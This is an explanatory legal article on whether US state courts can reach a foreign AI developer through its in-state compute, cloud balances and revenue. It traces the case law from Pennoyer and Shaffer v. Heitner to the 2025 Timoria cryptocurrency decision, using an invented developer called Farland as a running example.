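# Jurisdiction over foreign AI developers through compute and assets in the United States

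## What does a state need before it can bind a developer abroad?

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power to bind a particular defendant by its judgment. The US Constitution limits that power, and the limit matters most when the defendant is elsewhere, as many AI developers are. A foreign developer, meaning one neither incorporated nor headquartered in the United States, can sell to users in all fifty states without employing anyone in any of them. It may still have assets in the country, such as rented compute (the chips, servers and cloud capacity used to train and run models), its own chips in someone else's building, subscription money collected through an app store, or a registered trademark. A state that wants to enforce an AI rule against such a company will look at those assets first, because its officers can reach them but not the company.

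For well over a century, American courts let creditors sue an absent debtor by seizing whatever the debtor owned in the state. The seizure gave the court jurisdiction to try the claim. In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice of relying on seizure alone by also requiring links between the defendant, the state and the claim. Whether an AI regulator can still use local assets depends on which parts of the older practice survived that decision.

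Farland, an invented example, is a foreign AI developer with no office in the United States. In one state it has a $4 million prepaid balance with a cloud provider based there, 500 of its own chips in a rented data-centre hall, and $6 million due from an app store based there. It also holds a US trademark registration. The state requires AI developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. Farland has not published one, and the state seeks a $10 million penalty.

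### Making the rule, judging the case, collecting the money

To get its $10 million, the state needs three powers, and having one does not give it the others. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges, calls them jurisdiction to prescribe (to make a law that applies to someone), to adjudicate (to subject someone to the process of a court) and to enforce (to compel compliance or punish noncompliance). These categories developed from dealings between countries, but the handbook applies the same principles to American government at every level.

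The power to make rules reaches furthest. A government may regulate what happens on its territory, as well as conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect at home. The American Law Institute's current Restatement of foreign relations law, an influential summary excerpted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, recognises both grounds. Farland decided abroad to publish nothing, but if people in the state use its models, the state can argue that the decision has effects at home and that state law may therefore cover Farland.

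None of this gives the state's courts power over Farland. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in a 1911 case, quoted by the American Society of International Law, that a state may punish a person who acts outside its borders to cause harm within them "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power." Meeting that condition is the difficulty. In *Shaffer*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state may bind the parties to a dispute solely because its law properly governs that dispute, quoting *Hanson v. Denckla* (1958): "The issue is personal jurisdiction, not choice of law." An AI statute may therefore apply to Farland while the state's courts remain unable to enter a judgment against it.

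Enforcement, by contrast, depends mainly on where the property is. According to the American Society of International Law, American authorities may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even when the court that issued it had full power over the defendant. It adds that they may collect a foreign court's judgment from assets in the United States, even when no American court could have heard the original dispute. In a footnote in *Shaffer*, the U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point about enforcement between U.S. states. It saw no apparent unfairness in letting a creditor collect wherever the debtor has property, once a competent court has found that the debt exists.

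A sheriff who holds a valid judgment can therefore seize Farland's chips. That power does not by itself give a court the right to try the company that owns them, although American law accepted a version of the argument that it did for a long time.

### Judgments against people and judgments against things

The older law sorted lawsuits by their target. Personal jurisdiction, or jurisdiction *in personam*, is power over the defendant. Suppose a driver from another state hits a parked car, and the car's owner wins a judgment for the repair. The driver owes a debt, and the owner may collect it from anything the driver has, including a bank account in the driver's home state.

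Jurisdiction *in rem* is power over a thing, which a court exercises by deciding who owns it or who forfeits it. When a court declares a smuggler's boat forfeit, the ruling binds everyone, including anyone who claims a share of the boat but never heard of the case.

Jurisdiction *quasi in rem* falls between these two. It is power over the interests of named persons in a thing. *Shaffer* takes its definition from *Hanson*, which divides this jurisdiction into two types. In the first, the plaintiff already claims a right in the property and wants the court to confirm it against particular rivals, as when a bank forecloses a mortgage on a house. In the second, the plaintiff concedes that the property belongs to the defendant and wants to use it to pay an unrelated claim. For example, a caterer whose client never paid for a wedding might have the client's cabin seized for its value, even though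 no part of the wedding took place there.

The state's case against Farland has the same structure as the caterer's case. Farland owns its cloud balance, but the penalty concerns Farland's failure to publish a document. If the balance were the only connection the state could rely on, its case would be a property-only hook, which is an attempt to base jurisdiction on the presence of an asset with no other link between the defendant, the place and the claim.

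Lawyers doubted early on that these labels marked real differences. Holmes, as chief justice of Massachusetts, wrote that all proceedings "are really against persons" and differ in how many persons they affect. The U.S. Supreme Court cited the remark in *Shaffer*. On this view, a state that seizes Farland's balance is acting against Farland, whatever the pleadings call it.

### From territory to contacts

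*Pennoyer v. Neff*, the case that fixed the old categories, began when a lawyer, J. H. Mitchell, sued a former client, Marcus Neff, in an Oregon court over a bill that came, with costs, to less than $300. Neff lived in California, and his only summons was a notice that ran for six weeks in a weekly newspaper, the *Pacific Christian Advocate*. Mitchell won by default, and the sheriff sold Neff's Oregon land, allegedly worth $15,000, to pay the judgment. Neff later sued Sylvester Pennoyer, who held the land under the sheriff's deed.

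Neff got his land back. In *Pennoyer v. Neff* (1878), Justice Stephen Field reasoned that a state has exclusive power over the people and property inside its borders and no direct power over those outside them. Oregon had no power over Neff himself, who was in California and had not appeared in the case. It could have reached his land, but only through attachment, a court-ordered seizure or freeze, and Mitchell had not asked for one before judgment. The judgment was therefore void, and so was the sale of the land. Justice Ward Hunt dissented. He thought a state could choose whether to seize the property at the start of a suit or at the end, and he called the majority's distinction a "refinement."

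In *Harris v. Balk* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the territorial logic to a debt, which unlike land does not stay in one place, and reached an odd result. Harris owed Balk $180, and both men lived in North Carolina. Jacob Epstein, of Baltimore, claimed that Balk owed him more than $300. When Harris went to Baltimore to buy merchandise in August 1896, Epstein had the sheriff there serve him with a writ attaching his debt to Balk. Harris did not contest the writ and paid the $180 to Epstein's lawyer. Balk then sued Harris in North Carolina for the same money and won in the state courts, which held that the debt had never left the state.

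The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It wrote that a debtor's obligation "clings to and accompanies him wherever he goes," so Epstein could seize Harris's debt to Balk in Maryland while Harris was passing through. The Court required that Maryland law allow such an attachment, that the sheriff serve Harris within the state, and that Balk could himself have sued Harris there. Balk's absence did not matter. He had a year and a day to contest Epstein's claim in Maryland and did not try, probably because he did owe the money.

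Farland's app store is in the same position as Harris. The state can serve it with papers, and it owes $6 million to Farland, which is harder to serve. In 1905, a creditor of Farland's would have had an easier time than Epstein, who had to wait for Harris to visit Baltimore.

Forty years later, in *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), the Court changed the test for suits against persons. The case is unusually close to the AI case because a state was seeking money under its own statute. Washington wanted unpaid contributions to its unemployment fund from a shoe manufacturer, a Delaware corporation run from St. Louis. The company had no office in Washington, kept no stock there and made no contracts there. But it had eleven to thirteen salesmen who lived in the state, showed customers one shoe of each pair, and together earned more than $31,000 a year in commissions. The company argued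 that it was not present in Washington and that no court there could hear the case.

Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone thought courts should look at an absent defendant's contacts with the state rather than its presence there. Due process requires "certain minimum contacts," such that the suit does not offend "traditional notions of fair play and substantial justice." These contacts are links between the defendant, the place and the claim, and the test depends on their quality and nature, not their number. Washington could sue because the salesmen worked there regularly and the contributions arose directly from employing them. Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but disliked the test. He feared that words as elastic as "fair play" would let later courts take away a state's power to tax and sue companies doing business within its borders. A state that could not sue Farland might share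 that concern.

*International Shoe* dealt with personal jurisdiction and did not change the law of seized property. For another thirty-two years, a court could often proceed against a defendant's property even if the defendant had too few contacts with the state for personal jurisdiction.

### How much contact is enough

Modern courts sort a defendant's contacts with a state into two kinds. General jurisdiction lets a court hear any claim against a defendant, even one that arose abroad. It exists only where the defendant is "essentially at home," a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). For a corporation, home usually means the place of incorporation and the principal place of business. Farland has neither in the United States, so on this test no state has general jurisdiction over it, however many chips it owns there.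 *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction*, a lawyers' guide updated in August 2025, notes that a person can also come under general jurisdiction by accepting papers while visiting a state. That exception concerns individuals, so if a Farland engineer accepted papers at a conference, the court would gain jurisdiction over her and not over Farland.

Specific jurisdiction is narrower, reaching only claims connected with what the defendant did in the state. The *Primer* lays out the test in steps. First, the defendant must have acted on purpose, in the Court's words an act by which it "purposefully avails itself of the privilege of conducting activities" in the state. This requirement, called purposeful availment, protects a company whose product ends up in a state through someone else's actions. Second, the claim must arise out of or relate to the defendant's activities there. Even if both conditions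 are met, a court may refuse jurisdiction that would be unreasonable.

To decide whether jurisdiction is reasonable, courts weigh the burden on the defendant, the interest of the state where the court sits, and the plaintiff's interest in obtaining relief. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court took these factors from *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court*, a 1987 case about a Japanese manufacturer. The *Primer* adds the shared interests of the states. It notes that a defendant's home in another country can count against jurisdiction, but that courts rarely find a suit unreasonable once the earlier steps are satisfied. Farland could object that it would have to defend itself in an unfamiliar legal system far from its staff and records. The state would answer that it has a strong interest in its own safety law. Because the state is also the plaintiff,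 a court might fairly decline to count that interest twice.

Farland opened the cloud account deliberately, which helps the state show purposeful availment. The middle step is harder, because a penalty for failing to publish a document has no obvious connection with money in an account, and the state would have to establish one.

All of these limits come from the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. A nearly identical clause in the Fifth Amendment binds the federal government, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Fuld* that this clause allows a more flexible inquiry. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *Fifth Amendment — Due Process — Personal Jurisdiction — Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), credits the decision with bringing some clarity to a doctrine that scholars agree is "deeply confused." That clarity is of little use to a state,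 because the *Primer* explains that when a claim rests on state law, the contacts must be with that state, and business scattered thinly over many states may not be enough to give any one of them jurisdiction.

### What the $4 million balance could yield

Suppose nonetheless that a court let the state proceed on the cloud balance alone, as courts did before 1977. The state attaches the $4 million, Farland does not appear in court, and the court finds that Farland broke the law and sets the penalty at $10 million. The state collects only $4 million, because a judgment of this kind can be collected only from the attached property. As the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Shaffer*, such a judgment "does not impose a personal liability on the property owner." The state can recover at most the amount of its claim or the value of the property it attached, whichever is smaller.

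The other $6 million does not become a debt that Farland owes. *Pennoyer* relies on *Bissell v. Briggs*, an 1813 Massachusetts decision that considered the same situation. A creditor attaches a debtor's goods in one state, finds that they do not cover the claim, and takes the judgment to the debtor's home state to collect the rest. He fails because the first court had power over the goods but not over the debtor, so its decision about the debtor's liability counted only for disposing of the goods. The state would also fail if it took its judgment to Farland's home country, or to another American state where Farland had money. If the state had personal jurisdiction over Farland, Farland would owe the full $10 million, and the state could collect it from anything Farland owned in the state, whether or not the state's officers had seized that property at the outset.

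The cap is the value of what the state seizes, so seizing more raises it. If the state also attached the app store's $6 million at the outset, the two sums would equal the penalty. It would have to do so before judgment, because under *Pennoyer* a court cannot gain jurisdiction later by discovering more property. Each further seizure would also have the same disputed legal basis as the first.

A seizure can put pressure on a defendant well beyond the value of the property. Under the Delaware procedure in *Shaffer*, an owner who wanted to defend on the merits had to enter a general appearance, which exposed the owner to personal liability for the whole claim. Under such a rule, Farland could ignore the suit and lose $4 million, or fight it and risk $10 million. Leaving aside legal costs and the chance of a smaller penalty, fighting would make sense only if Farland put its chance of losing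 below 40 percent, because at 40 percent the expected loss from a trial equals the $4 million it would lose by ignoring the suit. Like the *Shaffer* defendants, it could first appear solely to argue that the court had no jurisdiction.

The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote that whether it is fair to subject a defendant to a state's courts does not depend on the size of the claim. That rules out an argument Delaware's defenders might have made, that the cap made the arrangement tolerable because an owner who stayed away could lose no more than the property.

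## What did Shaffer v. Heitner decide?

Heitner owned one share of the Greyhound Corporation, a bus company incorporated in Delaware and run from Phoenix, Arizona. In May 1974 he brought a derivative suit in Delaware, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, against 28 present and former officers and directors of Greyhound and its subsidiary. He alleged that they had led the company into conduct in Oregon that cost it more than $13 million in an antitrust case and $600,000 in fines for contempt of court. Neither Heitner nor any of the 28 defendants lived in Delaware.

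Two Delaware statutes made this possible. One let the state's Court of Chancery seize a nonresident's property to make the nonresident appear. The other placed the stock of every Delaware corporation in Delaware, wherever the owner lived or kept the certificates. No other state had such a rule, Linda Silberman noted in her 1978 law review article *Shaffer v. Heitner: The End of an Era*. The court signed the seizure order the day Heitner requested it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the order covered about 82,000 shares belonging to 19 defendants and options belonging to two more. The other seven defendants apparently owned nothing the court could take. A court-appointed officer carried out the seizure by having Greyhound block transfers on its books. The shares were worth about $1.2 million, and the officer's fees were $200. So far as the record showed, none of the certificates was in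 Delaware.

The 21 owners came to court only to argue that it had no jurisdiction over them. The Court of Chancery said openly that the purpose of the seizure was "to compel the personal appearance of a nonresident defendant." It routinely released the property of anyone who submitted to its jurisdiction. On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court spent most of its opinion on whether the owners should have had a hearing before the seizure, and only two paragraphs on jurisdiction. The court reasoned that Delaware's power came from the stock, so *International Shoe* and the defendants' contacts with the state did not matter. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in June 1977.

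### Marshall's argument

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, began with what remained of *Pennoyer*, the theory that a judgment against property affects the owner only indirectly. The Court had already weakened that theory by requiring, since *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), reasonable efforts to notify owners before a court disposed of their property. Marshall took this requirement as recognition that such a judgment directly affects owners by taking away their rights.

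Marshall, quoting a Restatement, wrote that the phrase "jurisdiction over a thing" is a "customary elliptical way" of describing jurisdiction over people's interests in the thing. A court that takes Farland's cloud balance therefore needs grounds that would justify jurisdiction over Farland itself. For an absent defendant, those grounds are minimum contacts.

Marshall thought this would change very little in many cases, because the presence of property often indicates real links between the owner, the state and the dispute. It would matter most when the property was unrelated to the claim and served only to bring the owner into court. If the Constitution forbids a state to exercise jurisdiction over the owner directly, Marshall wrote, "an indirect assertion of that jurisdiction should be equally impermissible." He concluded that *International Shoe* governs "all assertions of state-court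 jurisdiction," and in a footnote he overruled earlier decisions to the extent that they conflicted with it.

The argument shows that the same kind of test applies to people and to property, but it is less clear that the test must be equally demanding for both. Silberman argued for a lower level of minimum contacts in quasi in rem cases. On that view, a link too weak to support a $10 million judgment against Farland might still support one that took only its $4 million balance. Marshall rejected the size of the claim as a measure of fairness in a footnote, which counts heavily against Silberman's view, although Marshall was answering people who wanted no contacts test at all.

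### Replies to the defenders of seizure

The main argument for the old rule, given in the Restatement, was that a wrongdoer should not escape payment "by the expedient of removing his assets" to a place where his creditor cannot sue him. Marshall replied that courts had applied the rule whether or not the owner had moved anything to escape a creditor. At most, he thought, the argument justified freezing property as security while the creditor sued in a court with proper jurisdiction. He also doubted that moving assets between states helped debtors much, since the Full Faith and Credit Clause of the Constitution makes one state's valid personal judgment enforceable in all the others.

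This last point is weaker when the debtor is a foreign developer, because the clause helps a creditor who can first win a judgment somewhere in the United States. Each Greyhound director presumably lived in some state, where Heitner could have sued that director. Farland is not at home in any state, so its creditors may have no American court in which to win that first judgment.

Defenders of seizure also valued its certainty, because a lawyer could file suit knowing that the court would hear it. Marshall answered that courts could easily apply *International Shoe* "in the vast majority of cases." In the other cases, he thought that avoiding the question of jurisdiction might mean sacrificing fairness, and "[t]hat cost is too high." He was too optimistic about how easy the test would be. In *Shaffer* itself, Justice William Brennan agreed with six other justices that minimum contacts was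 the right test but disagreed with them about how it applied to the defendants.

The remaining argument for the rule was its age. As late as 1917, in *Pennington v. Fourth National Bank*, the Court had written that the Constitution "presents no obstacle" to a state's seizing an absent debtor's property, and had given bank deposits as an example. Marshall conceded that the Court had never held otherwise. He counted this history as evidence for the rule but did not treat it as decisive, because "ancient forms that are no longer justified" can be as unfair as new procedures.

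The history also helped creditors less than it seemed to. Silberman describes an early English form of attachment that influenced American practice. The sheriff seized a defendant's goods because the case could not proceed until the defendant appeared, and returned them once he did. Like Delaware's procedure, this put pressure on absent defendants. But if the defendant stayed away, the Crown kept the goods and the plaintiff got nothing.

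### Did the directors have other ties to Delaware?

Heitner also argued that even if the stock was not enough, Delaware had jurisdiction because the defendants were officers and directors of a Delaware corporation and the state had a strong interest in how they ran it. Marshall rejected this. He wrote that if the legislature had considered that interest so important, it would have passed a statute about directors. The statute it did pass covered nonresidents with property in Delaware, so it reached directors only if they owned some, and seven of the defendants had escaped because they did not. Several other states treated accepting a directorship as consent to suit, but Delaware did not. Delaware's interest might justify applying its law to the defendants, but Marshall wrote that they "have simply had nothing to do with the State of Delaware" and had no reason to expect to be sued there.

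Brennan accepted the new test but dissented from this part of the opinion. He objected that the Court should not have reached the question. Heitner had not relied on the directors' contacts with Delaware in the state's courts, which had thought them irrelevant, and the Court's ruling denied him the usual opportunity to gather evidence of them. Since the majority had decided the question anyway, Brennan answered that a state can generally hear a derivative suit against the managers of a company it has chartered. The directors had chosen a long-term relationship with a Delaware corporation. They exercised powers under Delaware law and were eligible for its benefits, including interest-free loans. Delaware had an interest in compensating local companies, enforcing its rules for managers, and providing a convenient court for such suits.

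Brennan also wanted to link jurisdiction more closely to choice of law. He thought that if a state's law could fairly apply to a defendant, that should be "highly relevant" to whether the state's courts have jurisdiction over the defendant. This approach would help a state that wanted to penalise Farland, because the state could cite its interest in AI safety and the effects of Farland's decisions on local users. But no other justice joined Brennan's opinion, and the majority required purposeful conduct by the defendant in the forum state.

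Farland has at least done more of that than the directors had. It chose a cloud provider in the state and paid it $4 million, whereas they had bought stock in a national market. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result but did not join Marshall's opinion, thought this kind of difference mattered. In his view, due process requires fair warning that an activity may expose a person to a state's courts. Someone who visits a state, or buys land or opens a bank account there, knowingly takes "some risk" that the state will use its power, but someone who buys shares on the open market does not, especially when no other state would treat those shares as located in Delaware. Stevens also objected that Delaware made owners choose between losing their stock and accepting unlimited liability.

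A prepaid cloud balance looks much like the bank account in Justice Stevens's example. The state could quote his opinion but could not rely on it as binding law, because no other justice joined it.

Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but reserved judgment on property "indisputably and permanently located within a State," by which he chiefly meant land. He thought the old rule might offer certainty for land without much loss of fairness, and Stevens agreed. Farland owns no land. Its 500 chips are certainly in the state today, but they are hardly there permanently, since they could be trucked across the border tomorrow.

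### What the Court left open

*Shaffer* left much litigation over property intact. When the parties are fighting over the property itself, Marshall wrote, it would be "unusual" for the state where it is located to lack jurisdiction. Owners normally expect that state to protect their interest in the property, the state needs a peaceful way to settle who owns what, and the records and witnesses are probably nearby. If Farland and the landlord of its data-centre hall both claimed the chips, a local court could very likely decide between them. In the related area of forfeiture, a federal appeals panel treated *Shaffer* as a decision about quasi in rem suits only. That case, *United States v. Tarek Obaid*, concerned a Saudi citizen's shares in the software company Palantir.

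A claim can also arise from owning property even when nobody disputes the ownership. Marshall's example was an injury on an absentee owner's land. If one of Farland's servers caught fire and burned a technician, the technician's suit would be another example. The state's penalty claim is harder to fit into this category, because the law would require the same safety framework from Farland even if it had never owned a chip.

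Marshall left two other uses of property in place. A state may hold property as security for a suit in another court, and a creditor may collect from it once a court with jurisdiction has found that the debt is owed. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has relied on his footnote about collection in a dispute over a foreign arbitration award. Marshall also said he was not questioning the special rules for personal status, which let a court grant a divorce when one spouse is outside the state.

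### When no other court is available

Footnote 37 of the opinion matters more for foreign companies. In it, Marshall wrote that the Court was not considering whether property alone is enough for jurisdiction "when no other forum is available to the plaintiff." Heitner's case did not raise that question. Brennan, for one, assumed that another state could have heard the case.

Lawyers call this idea jurisdiction by necessity. *Jurisdiction by Necessity and the Regulation of the Transnational Corporate Actor* (Nwapi, 2014) describes it as an emerging doctrine and "a safety valve." It allows a court to hear a case normally outside its territorial jurisdiction if no other court could hear it, or if the plaintiff could not reasonably be expected to sue elsewhere. Eleven years after *Shaffer*, the doctrine was still a proposal in the United States. *Jurisdiction by Necessity* (Troutman, 1988) set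 out a possible basis for it and weighed its advantages and disadvantages. Troutman was concerned about plaintiffs whose claims arise in the United States but who must sue the defendant in its own country, where the courts may be hostile to them.

Footnote 37 is narrower than Nwapi's definition because it mentions only whether another forum is available, not whether using it would be reasonable. Farland's home country has courts with power over Farland, so the state would have to argue that those courts would not hear this claim. That argument has some force, because under an old principle one state will not enforce another's penal laws. Justice Antonin Scalia used this principle to explain an 1859 New York decision. If the courts of Farland's home country applied it to a $10 million penalty, the state could turn only to its own courts.

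The argument would cover far too many cases. Governments can seldom rely on foreign courts to collect their penalties, so almost any regulatory penalty against an absent company would qualify, and a state could escape *Shaffer* by being the plaintiff. In *International Shoe*, Washington was suing for money owed under its own statute, and the Court still required contacts between the company and the state. A judge might well accept the necessity argument from an injured user who has nowhere else to sue but reject it from a regulator. Farland's state can raise footnote 37, but a legislature would be unwise to design an AI law around it.

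### Seizing an insurer's promise

Three years after *Shaffer*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied its rule to property that existed only as a contractual promise. In *Rush v. Savchuk* (1980), Rush and Savchuk both lived in Indiana when a car Rush was driving crashed there and injured Savchuk, his passenger. Savchuk moved to Minnesota the following year and later sued Rush there. His claim would have failed in Indiana, where a statute barred it and the two-year deadline for suing had passed. Rush had no contacts with Minnesota, but his insurer, State Farm, did business in the state. Savchuk therefore had the court seize State Farm's duty to defend Rush and pay any damages, as if that duty were a debt.

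New York's highest court had approved this technique in *Seider v. Roth* (1966). The Minnesota Supreme Court also approved it, and did so again after the U.S. Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Shaffer*. It thought the insurance policy, unlike the Greyhound stock in *Shaffer*, was closely related to the suit, which arose from an accident.

Marshall, again writing for the majority, disagreed. The policy determined who would run Rush's defence and pay for it, which concerned "the conduct, not the substance, of the litigation." The location of the debt did not support jurisdiction either. State Farm did business in all fifty states, so on Savchuk's theory the debt was in all of them and gave no one state a better claim than another.

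Savchuk also argued that Rush was a defendant in name only, because State Farm would pay, Savchuk had reduced his demand to the policy's $50,000 limit, and Rush could not have spent the insurance money on anything else. Marshall doubted that Rush had so little at stake. He also held that each defendant must have its own contacts with the state, so the Minnesota court could not attribute State Farm's contacts to Rush. Minnesota's interest in helping its residents and regulating insurers could not make up for the missing contacts. Brennan and Stevens dissented.

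The $6 million the app store owes Farland raises a similar problem. The store's headquarters and business in the state are the store's contacts, and after *Rush* the state cannot treat them as Farland's merely because the store owes Farland money. Unlike Rush, who had no say in where State Farm did business, Farland chose to sell through the store, and some of the money may come from users in the state. But those facts concern Farland's sales, and the state would have to prove them whether or not it seized the debt.

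### Does the rule reach every old form of jurisdiction?

Marshall had written about "all assertions" of jurisdiction, and Open Casebook's *Burnham v. Superior Court* notes that lower courts struggled to decide how seriously to take him. It was unclear, for example, whether a state could still gain jurisdiction over visitors by handing them court papers while they were in the state.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Burnham v. Superior Court of California* (1990). Dennis Burnham, of New Jersey, visited California in January 1988 on business and to see his children. When he brought one of them back to his estranged wife's house, he was served with a California summons and her divorce petition. All nine justices agreed that California could hear the case, but they disagreed on why.

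Scalia relied on tradition. He thought it enough that American courts had accepted jurisdiction over visitors when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 and still accepted it. He read *Shaffer* as a case about absent defendants. When their only contact is property, he wrote, that property "must, like other minimum contacts, be related to the litigation." He admitted that his method differed from that of Marshall, who had judged for himself whether an old practice was fair. Scalia allowed that such independent review might be proper for a practice that very few states followed, and he noted that Delaware's rule about the location of stock may have been unique.

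Brennan, writing for four justices, thought that all rules of jurisdiction, "even ancient ones," must satisfy contemporary ideas of due process. He wrote that *Shaffer*'s method applied beyond seized property, even if its holding might not. He found jurisdiction over visitors generally fair, partly because they benefit from the state's roads, police and courts. Scalia replied that three days of such benefits were too little to justify power over everything Burnham had acquired in ten years of marriage, and over custody of his children.

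Only two justices joined Scalia's discussion of *Shaffer*. Justice Byron White joined most of the rest of the opinion but not that part, and Stevens joined neither side, so neither reading of *Shaffer* had a majority. The result complicates what *Realism, Formalism, and Personal Jurisdiction* (2024) calls the standard account, in which courts replaced formal territorial rules with a more realistic look at a defendant's contacts. A territorial rule survived in *Burnham*, and several justices defended it because it was traditional.

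The disagreement does not help a state that can rely only on Farland's property. Farland is absent, so even under Scalia's narrow reading the cloud balance must be related to the penalty, and Brennan's reading is at least as demanding. Scalia wrote that he was "in no way receding from" the holding of *Shaffer*, and no other justice proposed abandoning it.

### How settled is the rule?

*Shaffer*'s core rule, which has held for nearly fifty years, is that a state court may not try a claim against an absent owner merely because the owner has unrelated property in the state. In *Timoria v. Anis*, an October 2025 decision, a company wanted to use jurisdiction over a cryptocurrency to impose obligations on the people who held or claimed it. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which had signed Heitner's seizure order, observed that quasi in rem jurisdiction has been "constitutionally fraught" since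 *Shaffer*.

The reverse question, whether a court with jurisdiction over a company also gains control of its property elsewhere, is less settled. The South Carolina Supreme Court held that it does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the U.S. Supreme Court to review that decision in *Atlas Turner Inc. v. Welch*, but the justices declined in January 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

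If *Shaffer* itself is challenged, the challenge will probably start from history. Nineteenth-century judges were at least as familiar with seizing an absent debtor's property as with serving papers on a visitor, and a Court that cared mainly about tradition might ask why only serving the visitor is still enough for jurisdiction. Scalia's test would not easily bring seizure back, because it also depended on whether states still generally follow the practice, and they do not. But they stopped because the Court made them, so their present practice is weak evidence that Americans came to think seizure unfair.

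The Court's most recent major decision about an old basis of state jurisdiction is *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023). Howe's *Court upholds state corporate registration law in major personal jurisdiction case* reports that a narrow majority upheld a Pennsylvania law that lets people sue any company doing business there, even over events in another state. Although the result appears to support older forms of jurisdiction, *Personal Jurisdiction After Mallory* argues that Scalia's approach would probably have favoured the railway, because no other state treats doing business as consent to such suits. The decision depended on what a company accepts when it registers to do business in a state, and the majority did not revive jurisdiction based on unrelated property.

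## Where are a cloud account, a chip and a revenue stream located, and is location enough?

Before a state court can act on Farland's property, it must decide whether the property is in the state and whether its owner has the minimum contacts that *Shaffer* requires. Delaware's Court of Chancery takes the questions in that order, and a plaintiff who fails on either one loses. At the first step, the property's presence in the state takes the place of a long-arm statute, which lists when a state's courts may summon people from outside the state. The Constitution imposes the second requirement, so the legislature cannot waive it.

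Land and chips have physical locations, though chips can move. A debt has only the location the law assigns it, which lawyers call its situs. In *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965), a dispute over which state could take unclaimed money, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a debt "is not physical matter which can be located on a map." In a passage that appears in *Escheat*, an article on unclaimed property, Judge Benjamin Cardozo called the situs of intangibles "in truth a legal fiction" and explained that courts use the creditor's home for some purposes and the debtor's home or place of business for others. If Farland's cloud balance counts as a debt, Farland is the creditor of both the cloud provider and the app store. Its $10 million would then be abroad under the creditor rule and in the state under the debtor rule.

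### The casino's missing ether

*Timoria*, the Delaware cryptocurrency case, addresses both questions in detail. In May 2022 Duelbits, an online casino organised in Curaçao, hired two customer-support agents: Mohammed Al Waslati, who lived in Saudi Arabia, and Chaib Anis, who lived in Algeria. Agents could resend a payment if a customer complained that it had gone missing. Between December 2023 and July 2025, Al Waslati authorised three transfers and Anis nineteen, all to one cryptocurrency address whose owner was unknown. The transfers totalled about 1,065 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, worth some $3.7 million.

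Duelbits discovered the transfers on July 27, 2025. The next day it assigned its claims to Timoria LLC, a Delaware company it owned. A week later Timoria sued in Delaware, seeking an order that would forbid anyone to move the ether and require the former agents and several cryptocurrency exchanges to help identify whoever claimed it. Al Waslati answered that he had no contacts with Delaware. Timoria then dropped him as a defendant but still sought an order that would bind him. Anis never appeared.

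In *Timoria LLC v. Chaib Anis*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2025) treated the cryptocurrency ether as intangible property, which the common law places at its owner's home. No Delaware court had previously decided where a cryptocurrency is located. Laster rejected the theory that it is located wherever its private key is kept. The key is a long secret number that lets its holder move the ether. The theory gives a clear answer when the key is stored on a physical device, but a key in an online wallet is no easier to locate than the currency itself. An English court had applied the same owner's-home rule in 2020 to 64 bitcoins lost to an apparent fraud.

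Laster did not rule out that ether might also be in other places. Some lawyers would place it wherever a computer keeps a copy of the network's shared ledger, which could mean thousands of places at once. Laster thought that implausible. Others would place it wherever someone can access it. American courts have generally not taken that approach to electronic assets, but Singapore's High Court accepted jurisdiction in a dispute over a valuable digital token when the claimant knew the defendant only by an online alias and argued that no other court was appropriate.

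Under the owner's-home rule, the ether was in Delaware because Timoria, a Delaware company, claimed to own it. Al Waslati called this circular because it assumed that Timoria would win. Laster replied that at this stage a court takes the allegations in a complaint as true. The ether had belonged to a Curaçao company when it disappeared, and Al Waslati made the better argument that if Duelbits could move the ether to Delaware by signing over its claims, it could move it anywhere. Laster thought this had "considerable force" but dealt with it under minimum contacts.

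### Property that happens to be in the state

The argument succeeded there, and Laster dismissed the case. The agents had no reason to expect a lawsuit in Delaware, though they might have expected one in Curaçao. Delaware's only connection with the dispute was an assignment that Duelbits made after the ether was gone.

Laster contrasted ether with property that has a firmer tie to a state. Land cannot be moved, so anyone who claims a piece of Delaware should expect to argue about title there. A seat on the board of a Delaware corporation exists only because Delaware chartered the corporation, so its courts can decide who holds the seat, although they cannot use that power to award damages against the loser. Their power over stock is less certain, but Laster saw a strong argument that they can decide who owns shares in a Delaware company when the dispute depends on Delaware law. They had declined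 an earlier case in which the plaintiff wanted to undo a share transfer on the ground that it violated a Florida criminal statute.

Delaware did not create ether, and no statute or contract gave notice that ether was located there. The agents' service agreements named no court, and their choice-of-law clause specified "any country which the parties agree to."

The result goes further than *Shaffer*. Heitner's complaint had nothing to do with the Greyhound shares, whereas Timoria was suing to recover the ether itself. Marshall expected the property's location to be enough for jurisdiction in most disputes of that kind, but here it was not. Laster is a trial judge, and other states don't have to follow his ruling, but it is hard to see why a defendant should have to answer a suit in a place that the plaintiff's owner chose after the event.

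Laster said the suit could have gone ahead if Duelbits had been a Delaware company when the transfers occurred, because the takers would then have "metaphysically reached into Delaware." He said the outcome might also have been different if Timoria had shown that no other court could help, since courts have stretched their jurisdiction for particularly serious claims that could not be brought elsewhere.

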